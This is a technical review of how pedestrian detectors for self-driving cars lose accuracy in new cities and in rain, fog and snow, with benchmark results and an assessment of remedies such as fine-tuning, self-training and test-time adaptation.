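The labelling procedure gives a second indication. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then checked the video and the matching clear image, and marked as unreadable any region whose label changed. Sakaridis and colleagues rescored a third network, DeepLabv3+, as if it had correctly flagged every unreadable region. Its person score rose by 9.7 points in fog, from 53.5 to 63.2, but by only 2.8 at night, 1.6 in rain and 1.0 in snow. In snow, therefore, nearly all its errors on people were in places that a human could read.

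This method probably understates the sensing problem. A clear image from another day can reveal a buried kerb but not a pedestrian, who will have moved on. If snow hid someone throughout the video, that person has no label, so failing to detect them does not count as an error. In fog, rain and snow, the camera was behind the windscreen, so the test does not cover snow building up on the lens.

The networks were even worse at recognising the snowy streets than the people in them. HRNet trained on Cityscapes had an IoU of 9.3 for pavements in snow and 0.0 for terrain such as grass. After training on ACDC, it reached 77.3 and 57.7. Even with such training, DeepLabv3+ had its lowest scores for road and pavement in snow, which Sakaridis and colleagues attribute to the two looking alike under snow.

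Weather accounts for only part of the gap between the Cityscapes and ACDC versions. The ACDC version also learned from images taken with ACDC's own camera, a GoPro. In a further experiment, Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ separately on 400 images from each condition and tested every version in snow. The scores are the mean IoU over all 19 classes.

| Trained on | Score in snow |
|---|---|
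| Cityscapes, clear weather | 42.0 |
| ACDC, night | 49.6 |
| ACDC, fog | 59.1 |
| ACDC, rain | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 70.5 |

The version trained in rain scored 21.5 points higher than the one trained on Cityscapes, although neither was trained on the snow recordings. That is three quarters of the 28.5-point gap between training on Cityscapes and training on snow. The rain and snow recordings share a camera, Swiss roads and dull light, which could all contribute. Training on snow added the other 7 points. Those 7 points are probably a better estimate of the effect of unfamiliar snow than the full gap, but they are averaged over all classes and measured against training in rain instead of clear weather.

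Training a network on bad weather does not necessarily make it worse in good weather. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes, compared with 80.4 when trained on Cityscapes alone. Its ACDC score barely changed.

### Weather in a simulator

Rain also keeps people indoors, as it probably did in the Leipzig recordings of EuroCity Persons. A simulator can change the weather without changing the crowd. *SHIFT*, by Sun, Segu and colleagues, used the CARLA driving simulator to set cloud, rain, fog, time of day, and the density of vehicles and pedestrians separately. It spread all the combinations evenly over the dataset, so crowding does not differ systematically between dry and rainy scenes.

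A Faster R-CNN detector trained on clear daytime images had an mAP of 46.9 in clear daylight, 41.1 under an overcast sky, 41.3 in rain, 21.0 in fog and 15.4 on clear nights. In this simulator, rain lowered mAP no more than an overcast sky alone did. Fog and darkness lowered it far more, and darkness matters for northern cities, where much of a winter commute takes place before sunrise or after sunset. Most of the errors in rain and fog were objects missed because their scores fell below the detector's fixed threshold.

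These figures average over six classes, including pedestrians, so they do not give a miss rate for pedestrians alone. The weather settings do not include snow, and increasing the rain does not change what simulated pedestrians wear. Sun, Segu and colleagues found a similar pattern of losses on the real images of BDD100K, which suggests that the simulator's ranking of conditions is reasonable, but the size of each loss may still be wrong. For example, real cars may throw up more spray than simulated ones.

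### Rain in Kirkland

Waymo also recorded lidar data in Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle, where about 98% of the frames are rainy. The Waymo Open Dataset is more than 99% dry. In *SPG*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained two lidar detectors on the dry data and tested them on both datasets. They then repeated the test with SPG, a program that adds artificial points where rain has left gaps. The table gives AP for the easier of two difficulty levels.

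| Detector and class | Mostly dry home data | Rainy Kirkland | Kirkland with SPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, pedestrians | 55.2 | 20.7 | 23.7 |
| PV-RCNN, pedestrians | 65.3 | 24.5 | 30.8 |
| PointPillars, vehicles | 57.3 | 34.7 | 41.6 |
| PV-RCNN, vehicles | 74.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 |

Pedestrian AP fell by 63% for both detectors, compared with 39% and 25% for vehicles.

The rainy frames had an average of 42,800 missing points, compared with 25,100 in dry frames from Kirkland. Xu and colleagues explain that raindrops change the surface of objects, so some laser pulses no longer return. Vehicles received 27% fewer points than in the home data. If pedestrians lose a similar share, someone who would return seven points in dry weather would return about five in the rain, few enough to count as a difficult case in Waymo's labels.

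The pattern of the missing points matters as well as their number. Rain removes points in irregular patches, which can erase a whole part of an object. Xu and colleagues deleted 17% of the points at random during training to match the average number in Kirkland, but this raised vehicle AP there by only 0.8 points.

For vehicles, Xu and colleagues could check whether the location caused the loss by testing PointPillars on dry Kirkland frames. It scored only 0.6 points below its result on the home data, so nearly all of the loss appeared with the rain. The dry sample is small, however. If 2% of the Kirkland frames are dry, it contains about 400 frames, roughly as many as two 20-second recordings.

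The dry check does not cover pedestrians, so their much larger drop is harder to explain. They are small targets with few lidar points to lose, but they may also be rare in Kirkland, as they are in Waymo's other suburbs, which would lower AP through false alarms. No detector was trained in Kirkland to provide a local baseline, so the falls of 35 and 41 points in pedestrian AP do not measure transfer loss.

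SPG divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which of them lie inside an object. During training, which requires no recordings from Kirkland, it hides the points in a quarter of the occupied cells and learns to predict them. In use, it adds at most 8,000 points, in cells that it estimates are more likely than not to belong to an object, and passes the completed scan to the detector.

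SPG raised pedestrian AP in Kirkland by 3.1 points with PointPillars and 6.4 with PV-RCNN, which is 9% and 16% of the drop from the home data. Some of that gain is unrelated to rain, because SPG also improved PV-RCNN's pedestrian AP by 1.6 points on the mostly dry home data. The method can fill in a person whom the laser has partly captured, but if no pulse came back from someone, there is little in the data to indicate that anyone was there.

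### Recordings from northern winters

Kirkland's weather is wet rather than snowy, and snow recordings with detailed labels are scarce. Sakaridis and colleagues found 765 snowy images among the 10,000 with pixel labels in BDD100K, and reported serious errors in those labels. Aksoy reported that existing lidar datasets for snow are also small, and that most support only one task.

Aksoy works on ROADVIEW, a European project on automated driving in harsh weather that has tested vehicles in Finland at temperatures down to −34 °C. One of its datasets, Snowy Scenes, contains individually labeled laser points from 14.4 km of driving. At 40 km/h, that is about 22 minutes, too little to represent a city's streets and pedestrians. The detection results Aksoy presents for it concern cars. Combining sensors improved those results, but a camera and a lidar that are both covered in snow can fail together,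 as the 8.5-second comparison shows.

A larger collection is in preparation, with about 800 km of driving, 300,000 frames and 50,000 annotated frames. It includes varied weather, road surfaces and traffic densities. If enough pedestrians are labelled, researchers could compare snowy and clear scenes at the same traffic density to help separate the effects of weather and crowding.

Engineers can also filter a snowy scan before the detector processes it. The ROADVIEW team has developed a filter that deletes laser points caused by snowflakes, after finding that existing filters needed too much memory and time to run in a moving car. Deleting these points may reduce false alarms, but it cannot restore missing pedestrian points, and an overly strict filter could delete some of the few that the scan captured.

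### How much clothing matters

ACDC, SHIFT and the Kirkland tests do not isolate the effect of winter clothing. SHIFT changes the weather but not the clothes, and in the ACDC and Kirkland recordings, weather and clothing change together.

ACDC allows a rough guess at the size of the effect. HRNet's gap between training on Cityscapes and training on ACDC was 9.3 points larger in snow than in rain, and RefineNet's was 8.4 points larger. Thick coats and hats could account for some of that, as could white ground and falling snow. The guess also depends heavily on the network, since the difference was about −3 points for DeepLabv2 and 19 points for DeepLabv3+ (using versions of DeepLabv3+ trained on one condition at a time), the other two networks tested.

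Winter clothing is more likely to make people look unfamiliar to a detector than to make them hard to sense. A padded coat reflects light and laser pulses much as a thinner one does, and it makes the body larger. HRNet's person score of 83.3 in snow, where people were presumably dressed for the weather, suggests that a network can learn to recognise people in winter clothes. But an umbrella or a deep hood hides parts of the body that the detector may rely on.

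Comparing summer and winter recordings would not isolate the effect of clothing, even in a dataset such as EuroCity Persons that covers all four seasons, because lighting, foliage and road wetness also change. A cleaner experiment would have the same people walk the same route past the same parked car, once in light clothes and once in winter clothes, on a dry day with steady light. Repeating the walks under sprinklers, such as those ROADVIEW uses at an outdoor rain facility, would show whether clothing matters more when the sensors are also wet.

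Such an experiment needs many participants if the effect is small. A comparison of two separate groups needs about 3,800 people in each to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 12%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same people in both sets of clothes would reduce that number, because differences in height, build and gait would largely cancel out. Recording each person for longer would help much less, because misses of the same person are not independent.

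## Experiments that try to close the gap

A remedy can reduce the number of pedestrians a detector misses and help identify why it misses them. If training on labelled recordings from the new city raises the detector's score to the local baseline, the sensors recorded enough information and the detector was unfamiliar with something there. If recordings from other places work as well, the detector lacked examples or variety that didn't have to come from that city. If unlabelled local recordings are enough, the sites probably differed mainly in how things look. Most experiments change several of these factors at once, so their results can suggest a cause but don't prove it.

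### Labels from the new city

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which continues a detector's training on labelled recordings from the target site. Braun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on EuroCity Persons, then fine-tuned one copy on KITTI and another on CityPersons. For KITTI, they fine-tuned on half of the labelled images, about 3,700, and tested on the other half. CityPersons has 2,975 training images. "Hard" pedestrians in KITTI include people who are more hidden, or more cut off by the edge of the image, than "moderate" ones.

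| Training data | KITTI, moderate (AP, higher is better) | KITTI, hard (AP) | CityPersons, reasonable (LAMR, lower is better) | CityPersons, occluded (LAMR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target dataset only | 72.3 | 62.6 | 17.2 | 52.0 |
| EuroCity Persons only | 68.7 | 61.4 | 22.5 | 53.7 |
| EuroCity Persons, then target dataset | 80.8 | 73.9 | 14.9 | 44.8 |

The European detector had a transfer loss of 3.6 points of AP on KITTI without local labels, but finished 8.5 points above the local baseline after training with them. The gain over purely local training was larger for hard pedestrians, at 11.3 points. The network evidently learned something useful about partly hidden people from the European data that it did not learn from KITTI's images, and training on the local data then adapted it to KITTI.

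That adaptation may have little to do with Karlsruhe itself, because fine-tuning corrects for differences in cameras and box-drawing rules as well as in streets. A developer that keeps the same sensors and labelling rules in a new city would start with a smaller loss in performance, so it might gain less from fine-tuning.

Braun and colleagues concluded that datasets differ too much for a team to skip fine-tuning, even with a source as large as EuroCity Persons. That does not hold for every detector, since Hasan and colleagues' Cascade R-CNN matched the local baseline on CityPersons after training only on EuroCity Persons.

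A detector that performs poorly on a new dataset can still do well after fine-tuning on local labels. Faster R-CNN trained only on KITTI had a LAMR of 57.7 on CityPersons. Fine-tuning on CityPersons lowered it to 17.2, the same score as a detector that had never used KITTI. The KITTI training therefore made no difference for reasonably visible people. It helped slightly with harder cases, lowering LAMR by 2.5 points for occluded people and 1.2 points for small ones.

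These tests used each target training set in full, so they don't show a team planning a move how quickly accuracy rises with the number of local labels. Braun and colleagues plotted LAMR against the amount of training data within EuroCity Persons. It fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, from 10.0 with three quarters of the data to 9.4 with all of it. At that rate, each halving of the data would raise LAMR by about 1.4 points. But they drew the images at random from all 31 cities and started each detector from general ImageNet features. A detector that can already find pedestrians may need far fewer local images before the gains level off. In the Waymo results, adding the suburban scenes raised the suburban pedestrian score by 29%, which also suggests that local examples can help more than their number implies.

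### More varied training from elsewhere

Hasan and colleagues tried to avoid using any local labels by training in stages. They trained Cascade R-CNN first on Wider Pedestrian, a large, varied set of surveillance and street images that look little like the target data, and then on EuroCity Persons, which is smaller but resembles the target more closely. They did not train it on CityPersons or Caltech, the two test datasets. All scores in the table are LAMR.

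| Training data | CityPersons | CityPersons, heavily hidden | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | 10.9 | 40.9 | 8.1 |
| Wider Pedestrian | 16.0 | 57.4 | 3.2 |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7 | 37.7 | 2.5 |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 10.3 | 40.7 | 2.9 |
| Wider Pedestrian and CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7 | 39.8 | no score |
| All three merged | 10.9 | 43.1 | no score |
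| Local baseline | 11.2 | 37.0 | 6.2 |

The last two rows before the baseline use the same images in a different order. Merging all three datasets gave 10.9, no better than EuroCity Persons alone, while training on EuroCity Persons last gave 9.7. One likely reason is that EuroCity Persons supplies only about 17% of the merged set, so most of the training uses images that do not resemble the view from a car. Staged training ends with only driving images.

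On Caltech, most of the improvement came from the first stage. Training on Wider Pedestrian alone gave a LAMR of 3.2, and adding the European images lowered it to 2.5. Hasan and colleagues describe their Caltech results as close to human performance, but 2.5 is almost three times the LAMR of 0.88 they give for humans.

The gains did not extend to all pedestrians. For people 50 to 75 pixels tall, staged training scored 11.8 on CityPersons and 9.9 on Caltech, slightly worse than the 11.4 and 9.6 from EuroCity Persons alone. For heavily hidden people, it was 3.2 points better on CityPersons but 1.1 points worse on Caltech. The variety in web and surveillance images seems to have done little to improve detection of people far from a car.

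Staged training helped a small network much more. Training first on Wider Pedestrian lowered the MobileNet detector's LAMR on CityPersons from 19.1 to 11.4, slightly better than its local baseline of 12.0. This required no labelled CityPersons images, so the network evidently lacked varied examples rather than images of German streets. This is the more practical of the two results because small networks are better suited to onboard computers.

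### Matching features with unlabelled recordings

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses images recorded by driving in the new city, but nobody has to draw boxes around the pedestrians in them. One family of methods tries to make the network's internal features similar for the original (source) city and the new (target) city. In the adversarial form, each training batch contains labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The backbone turns both into feature maps. Detection heads predict boxes from the source features, and the program compares these boxes with the labels. A small separate network, the site classifier, receives features from both cities and predicts which city they came from.

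Training adjusts the site classifier to make better predictions, but adjusts the backbone to make that classifier's predictions worse. With *θ* for the weights of the backbone, *φ* for those of the detection heads and *ψ* for those of the site classifier, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\; L_{\text{det}}(\theta,\phi)-\beta\,L_{\text{site}}(\theta,\psi)$$

where *L*<sub>det</sub> is the detection error on labelled source images, *L*<sub>site</sub> is the classifier's error in telling the cities apart, and *β* sets their relative importance. If the method works, the classifier ends up guessing. The detection heads then receive target features similar to the source features on which they learned. The car does not need the site classifier, so engineers remove it after training.

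Even when the classifier can only guess which city the features came from, the wrong features may have been matched. The features of a pedestrian in the new city could come to resemble those of a signpost in the old one. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) warn in *MORDA* that adversarial training can fail to generalise when the two sites differ severely. Even perfectly matched features would leave errors where crowding differs, as the example after the Ben-David bound showed.

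### Self-training with a teacher

Self-training uses one copy of the detector, the teacher, to label the new recordings for another copy, the student. A typical version works as follows:

1. Engineers train a detector on labelled source images and make two copies.
2. The teacher processes an unlabelled target image with only light changes, such as a horizontal flip. The program keeps boxes with high scores as pseudo-labels.
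3. The student processes a more heavily altered version of the image, and training adjusts it to reproduce the pseudo-labels. Many methods also keep training it on labelled source images.
4. The program moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, and the cycle repeats with the next image.

*Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) uses a score threshold of 0.8 and the update

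$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow 0.9996\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+0.0004\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

At that rate, the starting weights still make up about half of the teacher's weights after 1,700 updates. This slow change keeps a few bad images from disrupting the labels.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared their method, SLE-T, with earlier ones in *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. Every method used labels from Cityscapes and adapted to unlabelled images, which were either daytime scenes from BDD100K or Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog. DA-Faster, an early adversarial method by Chen and colleagues, is the historical starting point. The table shows person AP at an IoU of 0.5.

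| Method | Year | BDD100K Daytime | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-Faster | 2018 | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| Probabilistic Teacher | 2022 | 40.5 | 43.2 |
| Harmonious Teacher | 2023 | 53.4 | no score |
| REACT | 2024 | no score | 51.4 |
| DINO Teacher | 2025 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| SLE-T, larger version | 2026 | 57.5 | 56.7 |

Person AP on BDD100K doubled from 2018 to 2026, but detectors also improved in that period, and the table does not give each method's score before adaptation. The unadapted Deformable DETR that Yao and colleagues tested scored 43.7 on BDD100K's daytime images, far above the adapted DA-Faster. Their locally trained version scored 74.9, so even SLE-T may still be roughly 17 points short of that, although the two use different networks. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues ran DINO Teacher on their own equipment, so the nine-point improvement from 2025 to 2026 is the fairest comparison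 in the table.

The fog test is easier than adapting a detector to a real new place, because the unlabelled foggy training images show the same streets and people as the labelled clear ones.

SLE-T's teacher is DINOv2, a large network that learned general image features from unlabelled pictures. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues added a small module for local texture, trained the teacher on Cityscapes labels and then froze it, so the student's training does not change it. They compared two ways of training the student: giving it the teacher's pseudo-labels, or having it match the teacher's features directly, without an adversarial classifier. Without adaptation, the student's mAP over all classes on BDD100K was 21.7. Matching features raised it to 34.3, and pseudo-labels raised it to 47.7. In fog, the scores were 38.7, 51.0 and 57.4. Feature matching achieved about half the gain of pseudo-labels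 on American streets and two thirds in fog, where only appearance changed. Combining the two gave 56.0 in fog, less than pseudo-labels alone.

They also adapted detectors to ACDC, the Swiss recordings of bad weather, with 400 unlabelled images per condition. In snow, the larger version of SLE-T reached an mAP of 55.7, against 49.4 for DINO Teacher, and they single out people among the classes with particularly large gains. But Adaptive Teacher, a method from 2022, already scored 55.2. The snow test set has only 100 images, so a half-point lead is not evidence of progress.

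### Missed people and forgotten streets

Pseudo-labels can reinforce a detector's mistakes. If the teacher gives a person in a hooded coat a score of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.8, that person gets no box, and the student is trained to treat them as background. The student then gives lower scores to people in similar coats. The teacher's scores also fall as its weights move towards the student's, so it becomes less likely to box these people with each cycle.

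A strict threshold does more harm when the crowd is denser. In the earlier hypothetical example, where pedestrians rose from 1% to 10% of candidate boxes, a box with a source score of 0.5 would contain a pedestrian about 92% of the time at the new site, but a threshold of 0.8 would still discard it.

Braun and colleagues deliberately corrupted the EuroCity Persons training labels to measure how faulty labels affect Faster R-CNN. Deleting 10% of the boxes raised LAMR from 9.4 to 10.2. Adding false boxes equal to 10% of the pedestrians, placed on things that an early-stage detector had mistaken for people, raised it from 9.4 to 12.7. False boxes at random locations did almost no harm, even at 50%. A convincing false label can therefore do more damage than a missing one, which helps explain why self-training uses strict thresholds.

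Missing labels did more harm when training concentrated on the hardest background examples. With a quarter of the boxes missing, the LAMR of R-FCN, another two-stage detector, rose by 3.0 points with this kind of training and by 1.7 without it. An unlabelled pedestrian counts as a hard background example, so this training emphasises it.

These experiments probably understate the risk, because they deleted boxes at random. If a quarter of all people in dark coats lose their labels, the network can still learn from the other three quarters. A teacher's misses are more systematic and could leave nearly everyone in a dark coat unlabelled. In SLE-T, the student's mAP was 1.6 to 11.0 points below its teacher's in all twelve published comparisons. The teacher scored about 65 on Cityscapes and 50 to 53 on BDD100K.

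Labels from a different viewpoint could break this cycle. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) uses roadside sensors to label objects for a passing car. A detector trained in a rural simulated town had a car AP of 59.2 in an urban one. Fine-tuning with the roadside labels improved it, and cyclist AP reached 76.1, compared with 68.5 for a detector trained from scratch. The gain for pedestrians is unknown, and the method needs roadside equipment, but a roadside sensor may detect someone the car can't see behind a parked van.

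Adaptation can also make a detector less accurate in the city where it was first trained. Training on the new site changes weights that the detector also uses at the old one, and without source examples, nothing in the training penalises a loss of accuracy there. Keeping labelled source images in each batch, as SLE-T does, provides such a penalty. Source-free methods, which use only the new recordings, have to preserve source accuracy in another way. An operator could keep a separate set of weights for each city, but that would not help with weather, which can change during a single trip. Adaptation benchmarks usually rank methods by their target scores, so a top-ranked method can still have lost accuracy at the source.

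### Adaptation while driving

Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use, without labels or a separate training phase. *FogTTA* (2026) adapts a detector trained on clear Cityscapes images to foggy ones, which arrive one at a time and are each seen only once. The detector is then tested on a separate set of foggy images, so the results do not count pedestrians it missed while adapting.

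Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested a real change of city. They trained SparseDrive only on the Boston recordings in nuScenes, then let it adapt in three districts of Singapore. They measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and the percentage of plans that would have led to a collision, neither of which is a measure of pedestrian detection.

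| District | Path error before | Path error after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Fang and colleagues report that adaptation recovered 10% to 36% of the lost path accuracy, measured against the Boston error of 0.61 m. This comparison mixes the effect of the move with the difficulty of Singapore's roads, because there was no baseline model trained in Singapore. In One-North, the error fell by 0.16 m, which is 36% of the gap to Boston. If a locally trained model had an error of 0.80 m there, the same improvement would be 62% of the loss caused by the move.

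The method adjusts only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million weights, or about 0.009%. (The paper's average of 0.11% across models is ten times too high, because its table gives the ratios in parts per thousand.) Each update took about 18 ms on a data-centre GPU. Two signals guide the update. One is the difference between where the model had planned to be and where the car actually went. The other is the entropy of the model's object scores, which for a score *q* is

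$$H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

Entropy is highest at a score of 0.5 and falls towards 0 and 1, so reducing it makes the model more decisive. This can move a missed pedestrian's score in the wrong direction. Lowering the score from 0.3 to 0.1, for example, reduces entropy from 0.61 to 0.33, so a more confident miss counts as an improvement. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that confident scores can be wrong, which is why they added the motion signal. But a missed pedestrian on the pavement may have no effect on how the car moves, and therefore no effect on that signal.

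To limit the damage, the program keeps the weights close to a moving average of their recent values, rejects any update that does not improve the last planning prediction, and restores the original weights after each recorded scene. In tests with artificial image noise, removing the rejection step gave another model, UniAD, a slightly higher collision rate than no adaptation (0.96% against 0.95%). Using the motion signal without the entropy signal raised the rate to 0.99%, even though the planned paths became more accurate. Even with the full method, results got worse in some scenes.

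The benefit also takes time to appear. In the noise tests, the three models tracked over time showed no improvement in the first five frames of a scene (about 2.5 seconds at nuScenes' labelled frame rate), so a pedestrian who steps out just after conditions change would not benefit.

In most of these tests, a human drove the car, so the recorded motion gave information independent of the model. A car driven by the model would provide less, because its motion would partly repeat the model's earlier decisions. Fang and colleagues tested five models in a simulator where the model controls the car, on ten routes with artificial noise. TransFuser++ had collisions on seven routes without adaptation and four with it, while two other models showed no change in collisions. Where the team tried several settings, it reported the one with the best driving score, which favours the method.

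Other work adapts planners trained in Boston or Singapore to the other city before they drive there. *RoCA* (2025) reports lower collision rates on turns when a planner is adapted without local driving labels than when it is fine-tuned with them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapts a driving policy using only a map and basic traffic information. Neither paper measures whether the car detects more pedestrians after adaptation.

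### Simulated streets

Lim and colleagues tried to prepare detectors for South Korea without recording any real training data there. They used digital twins (virtual copies based on maps and surveys) of one highway and three Korean cities. A virtual car with nuScenes' arrangement of cameras and lidar drove through 87 scenes, and the simulator labelled everything automatically according to nuScenes' rules. Reducing the frame rate to match nuScenes left about 3,700 labelled frames. They trained detectors on nuScenes with and without the synthetic frames and tested them on real Korean roads.

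| Detector | Korean pedestrian AP, nuScenes only | Korean pedestrian AP, synthetic frames added | mAP on nuScenes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (camera) | 3.3 | 8.3 | 27.3 and 27.8 |
| PointPillars (lidar) | 10.9 | 12.0 | 34.9 and 35.5 |

Adding the synthetic frames more than doubled the camera detector's pedestrian AP, but it remained very low. The lidar detector improved by only about one point. Average accuracy on nuScenes did not fall, presumably because the real nuScenes images stayed in the training set. However, an average over ten classes could hide a loss for pedestrians.

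It is unclear how much of the gain comes from Korean streets, because the synthetic frames also add more examples and more traffic. A fairer test would compare them with the same number of virtual frames from another country. All five members of the team work for MORAI, the company that makes the simulator. MORAI's digital twins copy roads, terrain and buildings, but that alone does not reproduce how local people dress, walk or gather at a crossing.

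Engineers can also restyle real labelled images, for example by adding fog, and keep the original boxes. In Yao and colleagues' tests, training on such images raised person AP by 14 points, but the test images contained the same kind of artificial fog. Restyling cannot recover anything the sensor did not record. SPG addresses missing data more directly by filling gaps in rainy lidar scans, with modest gains for pedestrians.

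### Cost, gain and risk

The gains below come from different datasets and scales, so their sizes do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs from the new site | Result for pedestrians | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled recordings, about 3,000 to 3,700 images in these tests | AP on KITTI rose from 68.7 to 80.8 | Lower accuracy at the old site |
| Staged training | Nothing | LAMR on CityPersons fell from 10.9 to 9.7, or from 19.1 to 11.4 with a small network | Local conditions missing from all the training data |
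| Self-training | Unlabelled recordings | AP on BDD100K reached 57.5 with SLE-T | Missed people become background |
| Test-time adaptation | Nothing in advance, but computing time in the car | Not measured in Singapore | The model changes after engineers have tested it |
| Simulated streets | Detailed maps and surveys | Camera AP in South Korea rose from 3.3 to 8.3 | Unrealistic people and behaviour |

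Staged training is the easiest first step to justify because it needs no access to the new city and keeps the car's detector the same size. Self-training also requires driving there and some extra computing. SLE-T's teacher takes about six to eight hours on two consumer graphics cards, compared with 26 hours for the largest DINOv2 model. The finished car does not need to run the teacher.

Local labels are expensive, but a team needs some to calculate a miss rate. Without one, it cannot tell whether self-training helped the detector find more pedestrians or taught it to ignore them. Once annotators are at work, labelling more images for fine-tuning costs less than starting from nothing, though the training and test images must come from different streets. The most useful people to label are probably those the teacher model missed or scored low, because pseudo-labels would otherwise count them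 as background.

Test-time adaptation has the weakest case so far for pedestrian detection. It might help with a sudden change that nobody prepared for, such as fog, but its training signals do not require the detector to find people it has missed. It also complicates safety testing, since two cars that start the day with identical software could have different weights by the afternoon.

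## What deployed vehicles show

Krzysztof Czarnecki's team at the University of Waterloo in Ontario reportedly trained a research car on German data. The car is said to have recognised Canadian pedestrians just as well as German ones, but to have failed in heavy snow. The story goes back to a WIRED article, *Snow and Ice Pose a Vexing Obstacle for Self-Driving Cars*, which the University of Waterloo's *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset Released!* (2020) lists among the press coverage of the team's snow recordings. If the story is accurate, the drive separated the effects of place and weather better than most published tests do. But it is an anecdote, and the team's technical papers from those years neither confirm it nor identify what failed.

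### The Waterloo car

*Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes CADC, a dataset recorded from a Lincoln MKZ with eight cameras and a 32-beam lidar. CADC contains 62,851 pedestrian boxes from three winter days in 2018 and 2019, but the paper reports no detector results. Only 1,187 of the boxes surround children, and these could come from as few as a dozen children, because one child can appear in up to 100 labelled frames of a drive.

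The detector in the story may have been AVOD, which combines camera images with lidar. Ku, Mozifian and colleagues (2017), in *Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation*, trained it on KITTI's recordings from Karlsruhe and built it into the Waterloo group's driving software, but their paper does not link it to the reported drive. They described AVOD as robust in snowy scenes, the opposite of the later story, but supported this with video and gave no scores for snow. On KITTI's test images, its pedestrian AP was only 42.8 at moderate difficulty, compared with 71.9 for cars, so even if it had recognised Canadian pedestrians as well as German ones, it would not have recognised them reliably.

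AVOD's design suggests one way snow could make a detector miss a pedestrian in plain view of the camera. To save computing time, AVOD discards every candidate box that contains no laser points. If snow blocked all the laser reflections from a pedestrian, AVOD would have no candidate box for that person, and its later stages could not add one. Snowflakes close to the car could also produce laser points in empty air, causing AVOD to keep useless boxes. It is not known whether this happened in Waterloo. In *Teaching self-driving cars how to handle the worst of winter* (Caldwell, 2020), Czarnecki warned that a self-driving car in such conditions "might miss a pedestrian".

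Later experiments show that detectors trained on clear-weather data from elsewhere perform badly on CADC, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of snow. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), the lidar detector PV-RCNN performed very poorly on CADC after training on clear scans from KITTI or nuScenes. KITTI's lidar has 64 beams, twice as many as the lidar on CADC's car in Waterloo. Because of this difference, *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) fine-tuned its detectors on half of CADC before testing them on the other half. It used KITTI-trained detectors unchanged on a snow dataset from a 64-beam lidar. A lidar detector trained in Karlsruhe might therefore do badly in Waterloo even on a clear day.

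Czarnecki's group has since built a much better test. For *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) searched more than 400 clear-weather recordings by the same car for a match to each of CADC's 74 snowy sequences, preferring the same road, direction and lane. Both sets date from winter, and some matched recordings are only a day apart. The snowy set has about 16,100 pedestrian labels and the clear set about 17,100, so crowding is unlikely to explain a difference in scores. Winter coats are also unlikely to explain it, since people in both sets were presumably wearing them, although they may put up their hoods only when it snows. The team found no close match for 21 snowy sequences, and for most of those it used a recording of a similar place elsewhere, such as a different car park.

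In preliminary tests with lidar detectors, Tang and colleagues observed that snow acts both as noise and as a distinct kind of data. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from what the sensor fails to record, and some from a lack of suitable training examples, as in the Swiss camera tests. The most direct check of the Waterloo explanation would be to run a German-trained detector on both halves of this dataset, after allowing for the different lidar.

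In the same work, a detector trained with human labels on every tenth frame and pseudo-labels on the rest had an AP of 70.8 for cars in snow, compared with 70.2 when people had labelled every frame. Neighbouring frames are 0.3 seconds apart and show mostly the same objects, so a company entering a new city with a fixed labelling budget would probably gain more by labelling fewer frames on each street and covering more streets. Tang and colleagues made this comparison only for cars, and detecting pedestrians may require human labels on more of the frames.

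### Waymo's preparations for snow

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began in warm places, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). In 2024, its cars drove 20.9 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix and 13.5 million in San Francisco. The company has moved from a spread-out desert city to a dense coastal one, but neither has snowy winters.

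Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) reports "tens of thousands of miles" of driving in snow, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The company was also expanding its operations in Detroit, Denver and Washington, and planned to test its system in winter weather there. It also tests on closed tracks, where engineers can make a car lose traction on ice, and in simulation, including simulated snow in New Orleans. By July 2026, it was testing in Philadelphia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

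Waymo reports these snowy miles alongside more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Even 90,000 snowy miles would be less than a thousandth of that total. Much of the Upper Peninsula and the Sierra is thinly populated, so those drives may include plenty of snow but few pedestrians. Winter driving in Detroit and Denver could provide both.

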